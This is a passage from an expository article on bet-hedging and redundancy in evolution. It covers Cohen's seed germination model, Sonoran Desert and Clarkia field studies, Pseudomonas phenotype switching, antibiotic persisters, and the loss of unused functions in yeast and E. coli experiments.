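where *μ* is the ordinary average and *σ*² is the variance. A strategy can therefore raise *G* by reducing the variation between years, even if it also lowers the average.

### How many seeds should germinate

Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year. In the simplest version of the model, years are good with probability *p* and bad otherwise, and seeds get no advance sign of which is coming. A fraction *g* of them germinates. Each germinating seed leaves *Y* seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while each dormant seed survives to the next year with probability *s*. The number of seeds is therefore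 multiplied by *gY* + (1 − *g*)*s* in a good year and by (1 − *g*)*s* in a bad one. The long-run growth rate is

*r*(*g*) = *p*·ln(*gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*) + (1 − *p*)·ln((1 − *g*)*s*).

Raising *g* slightly increases the good-year term at the rate *p*(*Y* − *s*)/(*gY* + (1 − *g*)*s*) and reduces the bad-year term at the rate (1 − *p*)/(1 − *g*). Growth is fastest where these two rates are equal, which gives

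*g** = (*pY* − *s*)/(*Y* − *s*).

If seven years in ten are good, each germinating seed leaves ten seeds in a good year, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, then *g** is 6.1/9.1, or about 0.67. The table compares this fraction with some others.

| Seeds that germinate | Growth factor, good year | Growth factor, bad year | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.6 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
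| 67% | 7.0 | 0.30 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 0.09 | 6.4 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.009 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |

Germinating every seed maximises a lineage's average yearly growth, and hedging lowers that average by nearly 30%. But a lineage that germinates every seed survives for 20 years only if all 20 are good, which has a probability of about 1 in 1,250. The rare survivors have multiplied by 10²⁰, so the average over all lineages is enormous, which is misleading because almost all of them are extinct.

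The best fraction to keep dormant is (1 − *p*)·*Y*/(*Y* − *s*). When *Y* is much larger than *s*, this is close to the probability of a bad year. If bad years came once a century, the plant in the example should keep only about 1% of its seeds dormant. If bad years never came, *p* and *g** would both be 1, and keeping any seeds dormant would be a waste.

Crops fit this prediction. *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms* (Gianella, Bradford and Guzzon, 2021) reports that domestication selected against bet-hedging and in favour of rapid, uniform germination. Farmers make good conditions more reliable, but they also select against dormancy directly, because a seed that doesn't sprout on time adds nothing to the harvest.

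In this version of the model, bad years kill every seedling, so some dormancy is worthwhile however poorly seeds survive in the soil. Seed survival matters much more if a few seedlings reproduce in bad years. If each germinating seed leaves 0.2 seeds on average in a bad year instead of none, the best fraction to germinate rises from 67% to 87%. In that case, all seeds should germinate if dormant seeds survive at a rate below about 0.64.

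### Thirty years of desert records

The theory predicts that species with more variable reproduction should germinate a smaller share of their seeds. Long-term records from the Desert Laboratory on Tumamoc Hill in Tucson, Arizona, show this pattern. Rainfall during the growing season drives most of the variation in reproduction, and the species most sensitive to it germinate the smallest share of their seeds.

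Jennifer Gremer and Lawrence Venable ran a stricter test in 2014 by calculating the best fraction for each species and comparing it with the real one. In *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*, Cuello, Gremer and colleagues (2019) used the same 30 years of data on ten species but modelled the effect of rainfall directly. They estimated how rain affects a seedling's chance of reproducing and the number of seeds it produces if it does.

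They also included competition, which Cohen's simple model leaves out. When many seeds sprout together, the seedlings compete and each leaves fewer offspring. In the version that Cuello and colleagues used, the density of seeds in the soil changes from *n* to

*g*·*K*·*s*_new·*n*/(1 + *a*·*g*·*n*) + (1 − *g*)·*s*_old·*n*,

where *K* is the number of seeds each seedling would leave without competition, *a* is the strength of competition, and *s*_new and *s*_old are the survival rates of fresh and dormant seeds.

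Competition changes what "best" means. A crowded population can't grow forever, so any strategy that persists has a long-run growth rate of zero once it is common. The researchers therefore asked whether a few mutant plants with a different germination fraction, *g*′, could increase among the residents. The mutants face the crowding that the residents cause, so their long-run growth rate is the average over years of

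ln[*g*′·*K*·*s*_new/(1 + *a*·*g*·*n*) + (1 − *g*′)·*s*_old].

If this is negative for every possible mutant, the residents' fraction is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning no rare alternative can invade. The geometric mean still determines which type wins, but the value of germinating depends on what other plants do.

The predictions accounted for 69% of the variation in germination between species. Species germinated less when their dormant seeds survived well, when they often failed to reproduce in dry years, and when their yields rose more steeply in wet years. Seed survival had the strongest association with germination. In *Evax multicaulis*, 83% of dormant seeds survive each year, so about 39% would last five years. In *Monoptilon belliodes*, only 27% survive each year, so fewer than two in a thousand would last that long.

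The model was better at ranking the species than at predicting what fraction of each one's seeds germinate. According to the regressions that Cuello and colleagues report, the model predicts about 71% germination for a species with average traits, but the actual figure is about 43%. The model may overpredict because it omits seed-eating animals, disease, temperature and competition from other species, and because the yields it calculates from rainfall vary less than the measured ones. Gremer and Venable's predictions, which used measured yields, were closer to the actual fractions overall but explained less of the variation between species.

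### A plant that germinates less than hedging can explain

In *Bet Hedging Is Not Sufficient to Explain Germination Patterns* (2023), Siegmund, Moeller and colleagues tested the theory on 20 populations of the wildflower *Clarkia xantiana* ssp. *xantiana* in California's southern Sierra Nevada. Over 15 years they counted seedlings, fruiting plants, fruits and seeds. In a three-year series of experiments, they also buried mesh bags of 100 seeds each to measure how many germinated and how many survived.

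About 10% of first-year seeds germinated in the western populations and more than 20% in the eastern ones. Under a hedging model, the best germination fractions were two to five times higher. Delayed germination increased long-term growth in only seven of the 20 populations, and germination was no lower where seeds survived better or where reproduction varied more.

Seed banks still matter to this species, since some populations appear to have survived only as seeds for up to four years in a row. But insurance against bad years, as the model measures it, doesn't explain why so many seeds stay dormant. Competition between plants, which the model leaves out, may be part of the reason.

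Short records could be part of the reason both studies found more dormancy than their models predicted. A 15-year record has a 74% chance of missing a disaster that strikes once in 50 years on average, and a 30-year record has a 55% chance. In Cohen's model, however, a disaster this rare justifies keeping only about 2% of seeds dormant, unless germinating seeds do little better than dormant ones even in good years. Rare disasters alone are therefore unlikely to explain the *Clarkia* results.

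### Seeds that respond to the weather

Cohen's original model assumes that seeds get no information about the coming season. If early rain makes a good season more likely, plants can do better if more of their seeds germinate after it. In a sequel, Cohen (1967) showed that the best possible growth rate rises as such signals correlate more strongly with later yields.

Suppose half of all years in the worked example begin with promising rain, and 90% of those years turn out to be good, compared with 50% of the rest. The plant should germinate 89% of its seeds in promising years and 45% in the others, which raises the geometric mean from 2.7 to 3.0. With a perfect signal, it would germinate every seed in good years and none in bad ones, and the geometric mean would be about 4.9. Dormancy would still be useful, but no longer as a hedge, because no seed would stay dormant in a good year.

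Gremer, Kimball and Venable (2016), in *Within- and among-year germination in Sonoran Desert winter annuals*, examined whether germination tracks conditions in 12 species. It partly did, but the match was imperfect, so some hedging was still worthwhile. Seeds that stay dormant in a good year may be hedging, or they may be waiting for a signal that didn't arrive. Seeds that did not sprout under any tested combination of conditions are better evidence of hedging, although the experiments can't have covered every signal that seeds might detect.

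Seeds also face risks within a season. Early seedlings have longer to grow, but a late frost or dry spell can kill them. In *Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments*, ten Brink, Gremer and Kokko (2020) extended Cohen's model to include this risk and found that a lineage with more dormant seeds can risk having a larger share of the others sprout early. For example, suppose early seedlings leave 15 seeds each in the 60% of years when the season starts early and none in the rest, while late seedlings always leave five. If 90% of dormant seeds survive each year, a plant without dormancy does best when 40% of its seeds sprout early. A plant that germinates only a fifth of its seeds each year does best when about 69% of those sprout early.

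Competition strengthens the effect. When early seedlings take space or water that later ones need, selection favours sprouting early. Sprouting early is risky, and dormancy spreads that risk across years. Dormancy can then evolve even if some plants can reproduce every year. The earlier result that dormancy vanishes when *p* is 1 therefore holds only if every year is good for every seed that sprouts, not just for the species as a whole.

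### Why hedging need not benefit the species

Selection can favour dormancy even without any benefit to the species, because a plant's sprouting and dormant seeds can carry the same gene for partial dormancy. In the worked example, a dormant seed leaves 0.9 seeds on average in a good year, while a sprouting one leaves ten. The gene still multiplies in good years through its copies in the sprouting seeds, and it survives bad years through its copies in the dormant ones.

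Suppose half of the seeds in a population carry a gene that makes 67% of them germinate each year, and the other half carry a gene that makes all of them germinate. After five consecutive good years, about 86% of the seeds would carry the second gene, but the first bad year would eliminate it. The hedging gene wins because it outlasts a competitor within the same population, whether or not hedging makes the species less likely to go extinct. Okabe and Yoshimura trace the general argument to work by Richard Lewontin and Cohen, which implies that the variant with the higher geometric mean almost certainly replaces the other in the long run.

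Delayed germination also benefits the species, since a population whose seeds all germinated at once would die out in the first bad year. In other cases, selection within a population can make its numbers less stable. Kim (2023), in *Partial protection from fluctuating selection*, modelled a population in which some individuals are sheltered from changing conditions, as seeds in the soil are. When crowding limited growth only weakly, selection favoured gene variants that made the population's size fluctuate more.

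Kim's result also complicates the desert evidence. Variable reproduction may favour dormancy, but a large seed bank may also allow riskier ways of growing to evolve. Field records of existing species can't easily separate these two causes, although bacteria have evolved hedging in controlled laboratory experiments.

### Small populations

Proulx and Day (2001) point out in *What can Invasion Analyses Tell us about Evolution under Stochasticity* that biologists first derived the geometric-mean rule for infinitely large populations. In a small population, chance may decide the outcome before a bad year arrives. If the two genes above began in equal numbers in a population that crowding kept at ten seeds, five good years would leave an average of only 1.4 seeds with the hedging gene, which drift could easily eliminate.

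Weissman, Raynes and Weinreich (2024), in *Beyond the (geometric) mean*, found in simulations that selection can oppose hedging in small populations and favour it in larger ones. This reversal occurred with realistic values for two organisms, including the poppy *Papaver dubium*, whose seeds germinate at different times. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, report that the reversal happens at a population of roughly 100 when the two types differ in geometric-mean fitness by about 0.01. Hedging therefore has a limit like the drift barrier, since it lowers average success immediately and may bring no benefit for many generations.

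Okabe and colleagues studied survival instead of competition. In one of their simulations, populations of 100 hedgers shrank by about a fifth every generation, while populations of specialists shrank by 40% in bad years and not at all in good ones. The hedgers had the higher geometric mean and survived more often for the first 30 generations. After 40 generations, slightly more of the specialist populations survived, because a few happened to have long runs of good years. This reversal is a weak objection to the rule, because the difference was so small that the team needed a million simulations to confirm it, and at least 98% of the hedging populations were already extinct by generation 40.

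Maximising the chance of survival can also require more hedging than maximising the geometric mean. Okabe and Yoshimura propose choosing the strategy with the highest ratio of average log growth to its standard deviation. They apply this to a butterfly that can lay eggs in a rich but risky habitat or a poor but safe one. The geometric mean is highest when the butterfly lays 62% of its eggs in the risky habitat, while the proposed ratio is highest at 41%.

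In the germination example, the same ratio is highest when about 17% of seeds germinate, while the geometric mean is highest at 67%. Judged by that ratio, the plant with 17% germination is less likely to die out. But its lineage multiplies by about 1.7 a year in the long run, compared with 2.7 for the plant with 67% germination, so the 67% plant will almost certainly replace it if the two compete in a large population.

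## Bacteria that evolve hedging in the laboratory

Bacteria allow a more direct test of hedging than desert plants do, because experimenters can choose how the environment varies and then watch what evolves.

### Random switching in *Pseudomonas*

*The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that lives on plants and doesn't normally switch visibly between forms. The researchers started 12 populations from a strain that makes smooth colonies. Each population spent three days in still broth, where mutants with other colony shapes arose. The researchers then spread a sample on a plate, where single cells grew into visible colonies. They discarded every colony of the original type and picked one colony of the most common new type.

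That colony founded the next population, which spent three days in shaken broth. The researchers again discarded the founding type and kept one colony that looked different, then returned its descendants to still broth and continued alternating between the two conditions.

In most rounds, the new colony type came from a new mutation. But in the ninth round, two of the 12 lines each produced a strain that made both opaque and translucent colonies. When the researchers spread cells from either type of colony on a new plate, both types appeared again. These strains didn't have a higher mutation rate in general, but they could produce a different-looking colony in every round without waiting for another mutation.

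### A switch that was already there

Gallie, Libby and colleagues (2015), in *Bistability in a Metabolic Network Underpins the De Novo Evolution*, traced the switching in the first line to the last of its nine mutations, which changed a single DNA letter in *carB*. This gene encodes part of an enzyme that cells need to make pyrimidines, which are building blocks of DNA and RNA. Putting that mutation alone into the original strain made it switch.

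The opaque colonies contain more cells with a capsule, a thick coat of sugars. Cells use UTP, a pyrimidine, to make both DNA and capsules. The mutation reduces the supply of UTP, and cells that run low are more likely to start building a capsule. Adding uracil, which cells can turn into UTP without the damaged step, reduced the share of cells with capsules. Adding arginine, which cells also need *carB* to make, had no effect.

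The original strain already had this switch, but only about one in 625 of its cells had a capsule, compared with one in 12 in the evolved strain. Cells with capsules grow about 3% more slowly, which would lower the evolved strain's average growth by only about 0.25%. The damaged enzyme also slows growth.

The second line reached almost the same result through a different gene. *Repeated Phenotypic Evolution by Different Genetic Routes in Pseudomonas fluorescens SBW25* (Gallie, Bertels and colleagues, 2019) traced its switching to a mutation in *rpoD*, which helps control when the cell reads many of its other genes. Both mutations seem to increase the cell's supply of ribosomes. In a newer model of the switch, ribosomes compete with inhibitory proteins for the RNA that starts capsule production, so extra ribosomes make a capsule more likely.

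Switching evolved again when the researchers repeated the last round from each line's final non-switching ancestor. It appeared in six of 36 populations from the first line and nine of 56 from the second, about one in six each. Five of the six new switchers from the first line had mutations in *carB*, and all nine from the second had mutations in *rpoD*.

The *carB* mutation causes switching in the original strain too, but Rainey and colleagues report that strains with it spread only because earlier mutations had made their immediate ancestor less fit than the original strain.

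### The experiment rewarded novelty

The researchers selected colonies for looking new, so a switching strain had an advantage it might not have in nature. They also founded each population from a single colony, so a switching strain didn't have to compete at the start of a round with faster-growing bacteria that couldn't switch.

Rainey and colleagues argue that both features of the protocol helped switching evolve, although the experiment didn't test them separately. Libby and Rainey later tested them separately in simulations. Switchers could replace non-switchers even if they started out rare and grew more slowly, and this remained true when the researchers discarded the common type less strictly or founded each population from more cells. The new forms didn't have to be well suited to the next environment, as long as they were different.

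The comparison with desert plants is limited, because a dormant seed is useful for surviving drought, whereas an opaque colony succeeded because the researchers had just thrown away the translucent ones. A closer natural parallel is *Haemophilus influenzae*, a bacterium that can cause meningitis. The immune system tends to recognise and destroy its most common forms. Repetitive stretches of its DNA mutate easily, which turns some of its genes on and off at random and gives a few cells a chance of escaping.

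Alternating conditions may not be enough to produce switching without a reward for novelty. One member of Rainey's team had tried to evolve switching by selecting for opposite changes in a single gene. The attempt failed because the bacteria usually reversed the first change through a mutation in another gene. Another experiment put *Salmonella* through seven rounds of alternating selection. It identified stretches of DNA that already made gene activity unusually variable, but no new switching strains evolved.

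### Dormancy that matches the length of a drug treatment

Many antibiotics kill only growing bacteria. Persisters are the few cells in a population that survive because they are dormant or nearly so. Their descendants are as vulnerable to the drug as the original population, so persisters aren't resistant. In *Evolution of Bacterial Persistence to Antibiotics during a 50,000-Generation Experiment* (2022), Mathé-Hubert, Amia and colleagues report that natural populations contain between one persister in 100 cells and one in 100 million. In 2004, Nathalie Balaban and colleagues showed that some *E. coli* persisters had stopped or slowed their growth before the drug arrived, much as some seeds are already dormant when a drought begins.

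Balaban's group later tested whether dormancy evolves to suit the length of a treatment. In *Optimization of lag time underlies antibiotic tolerance in evolved bacterial populations* (Fridman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2014), they repeatedly exposed *E. coli* to high doses of the antibiotic ampicillin. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021) describes the schedule. Each cycle lasted 23 hours and began with three, five or eight hours of ampicillin. The group then washed the drug away and let the survivors grow for the rest of the cycle. They ran at least eight to ten cycles, with two populations for each length of exposure.

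*Sleeping Through the Blitz* (Yong, 2014) reports that about one cell in 1,000 survived the drug at first, and about one in ten after ten cycles. The bacteria had evolved a longer lag, the time a dormant cell takes to start growing in fresh medium, but were no more resistant than before. The average lag evolved to 3.5 hours in bacteria exposed for three hours, 5.1 hours in those exposed for five, and 10 hours in those exposed for eight.

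A simple calculation shows why the lag should be close to the length of the exposure. Suppose that dormant cells wake at random after an average of *τ* hours, and that any cell that wakes during an exposure of *T* hours dies. A fraction e^(−*T*/*τ*) of the cells is still dormant when the drug disappears. A longer lag saves more cells, but the survivors then take longer to start growing. If cells that are awake grow at a rate *b*, the number of descendants is proportional to

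e^(−*T*/*τ*) / (1 + *bτ*).

This is largest when *τ* exceeds *T* by a little less than 1/*b*. For bacteria that double about every 20 minutes, *b* is about 2 per hour. The table compares the calculated lags with the ones that evolved.

| Exposure in each cycle | Best average lag in the calculation | Average lag that evolved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 5 hours | 5.5 hours | 5.1 hours |
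| 8 hours | 8.5 hours | 10 hours |

*Evolution of Bacterial Tolerance Under Antibiotic Treatment* reports that the evolved strains had eight mutations in total, and that reversing three of them restored the original lag. The longer lag also protected the bacteria from norfloxacin, an antibiotic they had not been exposed to in the experiment.

This dormancy isn't clearly bet-hedging, because the drug arrived on a fixed schedule. A cell that timed its waking perfectly would do better than one that woke at random. Yet the evolved lags varied widely, and some cells stayed dormant much longer than the exposure. Fridman and colleagues suggested that this spread might be left over from hedging in less predictable natural environments. But Camacho Mateu and colleagues point out that the ancestral population had no such extreme lags. They reproduced the spread in a model that assumes cells with longer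 lags also have more variable offspring, so the spread may be a by-product of how the lag evolves.

The calculation would change if the drug came unpredictably. Himeoka and Mitarai (2021), in *When to wake up?*, modelled bacteria that encounter an antibiotic only some of the time. The best single lag jumped abruptly to a higher value once the treatments became frequent, long or deadly enough. If the population could mix cells with two different lags, the best mix changed gradually as the danger increased, much like the best share of dormant seeds in a desert plant.

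Tolerance can also make bacteria grow more slowly when no drug is present. Researchers repeatedly treated *E. coli* with the antibiotic ertapenem for two hours at a time. Over several cycles, killing fell by a factor of more than 100, with no change in resistance. *DEAD-box ATPase–marked condensates coordinate compartmentalized translation and antibiotic persistence* reports that separate populations evolved mutations in the same gene, *serS*, and these mutants grew poorly in normal conditions.

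### When random switching beats sensing

Bacteria can also respond to a change after detecting it. In 2005, Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler modelled when this works better than switching at random. A cell that senses its environment has to maintain its sensory machinery all the time. Random switching doesn't require a sensor, but it always leaves some cells in the wrong state.

A simplified version of the problem has two environments, each lasting *T* hours on average, and two types of cell, each suited to one environment. The suited type's growth rate is higher by Δ, and cells switch type at a rate *H* per hour. While the environment stays the same, switching lowers the population's growth rate by about *H*, because that fraction of the suited cells switches to the unsuited type each hour.

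When the environment changes, a fraction *H*/Δ of the cells is already the right type, and about as many again switch before the old type falls far behind. The new population therefore grows from about 2*H*/Δ of the old one. Compared with cells that always match their environment, the loss in log growth over one period is

*HT* + ln(Δ/2*H*).

More switching increases the first term and reduces the second. The loss is smallest when *H* = 1/*T*, so cells should switch about as often as the environment changes. The best reserve of idle ribosomes is also proportional to 1/*T*, so it shrinks as changes become rarer.

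At the best switching rate, the average loss per hour is

[1 + ln(Δ*T*/2)]/*T*.

Sensing is better only if maintaining the sensor reduces growth by less than this. Suppose Δ is 1 per hour and the sensor lowers the growth rate by 0.01 per hour. If the environment changes every 100 hours, random switching loses about 0.049 per hour, so sensing is better. If it changes every 1,000 hours, random switching loses about 0.007 per hour and does better. The two strategies do equally well when the environment changes roughly every four weeks. Rare changes favour random switching because a cell that senses has to maintain a sensor it seldom uses.

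This comparison assumes that the sensor is always accurate and the cell responds at once. Rainey and colleagues note that random switching can also be better when signals are unreliable or change too quickly for the cell to process. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* (Nguyen, Lara-Gutiérrez and Stocker, 2020) explains that bacteria may behave as if conditions were constant when the environment changes much faster than they can respond. Antibiotics that kill growing cells create a similar problem, since a cell that becomes dormant only after detecting the drug may do so too late.

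### Are persisters a hedge or an accident?

Persisters look like a hedge, but they could also be cells that have stalled because something went wrong inside them. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues describe one argument for the second view, which is that many mutations increase persistence but biologists knew of none that prevented it.

More recent work weakens that argument. In the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, about 0.05% of cells become persisters spontaneously. Fung, Barra and colleagues (2025), in *A shared alarmone–GTP switch controls persister formation in bacteria*, found no spontaneous persisters in mutants that couldn't make (p)ppGpp, a chemical alarm signal. The signal promotes its own production and reduces the cell's supply of GTP, which the cell needs to grow. Once GTP falls below a threshold, the cell quickly becomes dormant. Slow growth alone doesn't explain the effect, because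 some slow-growing mutants with normal GTP levels had no more persisters than usual.

These results suggest that a specific switch produces persisters, but not that selection favours random switching. The alarm signal also helps bacteria respond to starvation, and that benefit alone could be enough to preserve it. Spontaneous persisters might then be cells in which the signal turned on by accident.

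Damage can also protect bacteria from antibiotics. *Differentiation between regulated and disrupted growth arrests allows tailoring of effective treatments* (Rotem, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) compared *E. coli* that had gradually run out of food with *E. coli* that stopped growing abruptly when exposed to a chemical that imitates starvation. The two groups survived ampicillin equally well while they weren't growing.

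The gradually starved cells had shut down in an orderly way, used little energy and recovered quickly when food returned. The abruptly stopped cells used far more energy, had leaky membranes and began dying sooner. Their recovery times ranged from hours to days, which helped some survive when ampicillin arrived with food. This variety resembles hedging, but it came from a failure to shut down properly. Because the researchers caused the failure deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how many natural persisters form this way.

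Some persisters may not be dormant before treatment. The review *Persistent Gaps in the Ultimate Mechanisms of Antimicrobial-Induced Bacterial Killing* (2026) describes cells that weren't obviously growing slowly beforehand, and notes that the antibiotic itself can push cells into persistence. Such cells respond to the danger after it arrives, so they aren't hedging.

If persisters were only a hedge against antibiotics, they should become rarer when antibiotics are absent. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues tested this in 12 populations of *E. coli* that had evolved without antibiotics for 50,000 generations, or about 22 years. Persistence stayed at about the same level in 11 of them. In the twelfth, it fell in one of two coexisting cell types, and only for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. That decline suggests that the usual level is higher than any minimum set by cell errors.

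It is harder to explain why persistence lasted in the other 11 populations. The populations ran out of food every day, and dormancy may have helped cells survive until more was added. Selection may also have been too slow to remove such rare cells. If one cell in 100,000 is dormant, a mutant that never made persisters would grow only about 0.001% faster. Over 50,000 generations, its ratio to its rivals would rise by only about 65%.

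Selection works much faster when antibiotics are present. Mathé-Hubert and colleagues cite experiments in which two or three treatments increased persistence 100- to 1,000-fold. Persisters could therefore begin as accidents and later become a hedge, once repeated danger favours strains that produce more of them.

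## What happens to redundancy when the environment stops changing

Most of the *E. coli* populations that evolved for 50,000 generations without antibiotics still produced persisters at about the original rate. Other kinds of slack can disappear much sooner. Slack that depends on a varying environment should shrink once the environment becomes constant. For example, the optimal ribosome reserve falls to zero when nutrients are always plentiful.

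### Simulated metabolisms in constant and changing media

Soyer and Pfeiffer (2010), in *Evolution under Fluctuating Environments Explains Observed Robustness in Metabolic Networks*, tested this prediction by simulating the evolution of metabolism. Their model has 32 possible molecules, each defined by which of five chemical groups it carries. Enzymes move a group from one molecule to another, and transporters let molecules into and out of the cell. To grow, a cell has to turn the molecules in its medium into the four that make up its biomass.

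Each simulation began with five enzymes and one transporter, all of them slow generalists. Mutations could duplicate or delete an enzyme, or make it faster at some reactions and slower at others. Specialists had an advantage, since a transporter that carried only one molecule worked four times as fast as one that carried two. Every enzyme and transporter also added to the material the cell had to build.

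The researchers ran 100 simulations in each of four conditions. Two used constant minimal media, each supplying two molecules, and the third used a constant rich medium supplying all four. In the fourth, the medium changed among these three, and a network's fitness was the geometric mean of its growth rates in them, so a network that couldn't grow in one of them had zero fitness. The researchers then let the networks from the changing condition continue evolving in a single constant medium.

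The table gives averages for each group of networks. The last row shows how much biomass a network still produced, relative to normal, after losing all copies of one of its enzymes. For networks from the changing condition, this figure applies to the rich medium.

| | Constant medium | Changing media | Changing, then constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent routes through the network | 1.2 to 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
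| Kinds of enzyme per network | 5.1 to 5.5 | 7.2 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Enzymes with more than one function | 7% to 9% | 24% | 4% to 5% |
| Output left after losing an enzyme | 15% to 18% | 48% | 15% to 23% |

Networks that evolved in changing media tolerated the loss of an enzyme much better, but this robustness was only apparent, because the advantage vanished when fitness was measured across all three media. In a second version of the model, where every enzyme kept a trace of activity in all its possible reactions, a small part of the advantage remained.

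The extra routes disappeared when the environment stopped changing. Deleting certain enzymes made these networks grow faster in a particular medium. The networks ended up with about 10% to 15% more kinds of enzyme than those that had evolved in constant media from the start, which suggests that their history had a small lasting effect.

Several simplifications affect what these results mean. At each step, the program calculated the effect of every possible mutation and adopted the one that raised fitness most, stopping when no mutation would help. The model therefore has no genetic drift, and every loss happened because it increased growth. Real populations behave roughly like this if they are very large and mutations are rare. The simulated cells also couldn't switch enzymes off, which probably exaggerates the burden of an unused route. Because the three media counted equally, the simulations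 don't show how rare a medium can become before a network loses the enzymes for it.

### Two routes to loss

A part that is no longer useful can disappear in two ways. Selection removes it if organisms without it leave more descendants, either because they save the resources the part uses or because the mutation that breaks it helps them in some other way. If losing the part brings no such advantage, it can still decay through mutation, as a perfect backup does. Wolf and Koonin (2013), in *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, draw the same distinction for whole genomes between "adaptive genome streamlining" and a neutral ratchet of gene loss.

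A simple condition combines the two routes. In a large population, selection can keep an occasionally useful gene if

*s*/*T* > *C* + *u*,

where *s* is the gene's benefit in a generation that needs it, *T* is the average number of generations between such occasions, *C* is the gene's cost per generation and *u* is the rate at which mutation breaks it. Soyer and Pfeiffer give the version without *C*, in which the gene lasts if its environment returns at least once every *s*/*u* generations. For the earlier example of a gene with a benefit of 10%, adding the median cost of a yeast gene shortens that interval from a few hundred thousand generations to about 2,000.

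A gene's fitness burden also affects how fast it disappears once it is no longer needed. At the yeast mutation rate used earlier, mutation alone would take about 2.3 million generations to disable half of the copies in a population. If disabling each copy also removed the fitness burden of a median gene, this would take about 100,000 generations. A mutation that raises fitness by several per cent can take over a population in a few hundred generations.

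Biologists can use timing to distinguish losses favored by selection from those caused by mutational decay. Selected losses should happen early, while a population is adapting fastest, and independent populations should often lose the same things. Decay should be slower and more random, and its rate should rise in proportion to the mutation rate.

### Yeast that lose their signalling pathways

Kvitek and Sherlock (2013), in *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks*, describe a clear case of loss favored by selection. They studied three yeast populations grown for 448 generations, or about nine weeks, in chemostats, vessels that take in fresh medium and drain the old at a steady rate. The cells therefore always had a little glucose and never starved. Kvitek and Sherlock sequenced DNA from whole populations at eight time points, which let them detect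 mutations present in as few as 1% of cells.

They found 117 mutations. Nineteen genes had mutated more than once, and 53% of the mutations in those genes affected three signalling pathways. One pathway senses glucose, another adjusts growth to the food supply, and the third briefly stops growth when the surroundings become too concentrated. About 73% of all the mutations probably damaged a protein. Mutations that cut a protein short were 7.6 times as common as expected by chance.

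Decay can't explain this pattern. These populations contained about a billion cells, so a neutral mutation that starts in one cell has almost no chance of reaching 1% of the population in 448 generations. Yet 19 independent mutations in the gene *MTH1* alone reached that level.

The mutants probably gained more from changing their behaviour than from saving the resources needed to make the signalling proteins. Damage to *MTH1* leaves the genes for glucose transporters permanently switched on, which lets the cell take up more glucose. Damage to *RIM15*, which mutated seven times, interferes with a resting state that helps cells survive famine but has no use in a chemostat.

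When Kvitek and Sherlock starved 18 of the evolved strains, all 18 died faster than the ancestor. Of nine strains with one mutation each, four also died faster. Earlier experiments had shown that three of those four mutations were beneficial on their own in the chemostat. These three mutations therefore helped in constant conditions but did harm during starvation, a trade-off biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy.

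The experiment is only indirect evidence about redundancy, because these pathways aren't backups for other parts. But they are useful mainly when conditions change, and selection began removing them within weeks. The loss was incomplete when the experiment ended, because so many mutant lineages were competing that only one of the three populations had any new mutations shared by every cell.

### Unused abilities in Lenski's *E. coli*

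Richard Lenski's long-term experiment, which also supplied the bacteria for the persister study, has grown 12 populations of *E. coli* on glucose in daily batches since 1988. The bacteria get no other intended food except citrate, which their ancestor couldn't use. Biologists have repeatedly asked what happened to the bacteria's ability to use other foods.

Vaughn Cooper and Lenski gave an influential answer in 2000. They used plates with a dye that shows how strongly cells respire on each of 95 carbon sources, and found many declines over the first 20,000 generations. Independent populations often had the same declines, which occurred mostly while the bacteria were adapting to glucose fastest. Some populations had become mutators, with faulty DNA repair that raised their mutation rate about a hundredfold, but they had lost only slightly more than the others, a difference that wasn't statistically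 significant. Cooper and Lenski took this as evidence that adaptation to glucose had itself caused the losses, as Cooper (2014) recounts in *The Origins of Specialization*.

*Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution* (Leiby and Marx, 2014) found that the dye readings predicted growth poorly. They indicated that the evolved bacteria had become worse at using glucose, although the bacteria grew on it much faster than their ancestor. In 156 of 702 combinations of strain and food, the cells respired but didn't grow. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth rates directly, and the table counts the combinations in which an evolved strain grew faster or slower than the ancestor.

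| | 20,000 generations: faster | 20,000 generations: slower | 50,000 generations: faster | 50,000 generations: slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal mutation rate | 118 | 58 | 80 | 52 |
| Mutators | 47 | 41 | 39 | 115 |

Strains with a normal mutation rate improved more often than they declined, even after 50,000 generations. The improvements are especially surprising because Leiby and Marx mostly chose foods on which the dye test had shown consistent losses. Among the mutator strains, declines became about three times as common as improvements, and five of the seven grew more slowly on nearly every alternative food.

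The number of mutations makes this difference plausible. At the normal rate of about one mutation per 1,000 generations, a lineage should acquire about 50 neutral mutations in 50,000 generations, spread over roughly 4,000 genes. An ability that depends on ten genes that selection no longer maintains would probably escape damage. Leiby and Marx estimate that the mutators had acquired 500 to 2,000 mutations that alter proteins, or about one to five for every ten genes.

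The strains' response to cooling was a further sign of decay. Many random mutations make proteins less stable, and cooling can partly compensate. The mutator strains had completely lost the ability to grow in 61 combinations at 37 °C, their usual temperature, but at 30 °C they grew in 35 of these. For the other strains, cooling restored growth in only six of 23. After 20,000 generations the mutators weren't unusually sensitive to heat, so the faulty DNA repair wasn't directly responsible.

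Some abilities still disappeared through selection. All 12 populations lost the ability to use the sugar ribose within 2,000 generations. Mutations that delete the ribose genes raise fitness on glucose by 1% to 2% and occur unusually often, about once in 20,000 cell divisions. With selection and mutation together, mutants should make up half of a population after about 400 generations, compared with about 14,000 for mutation alone.

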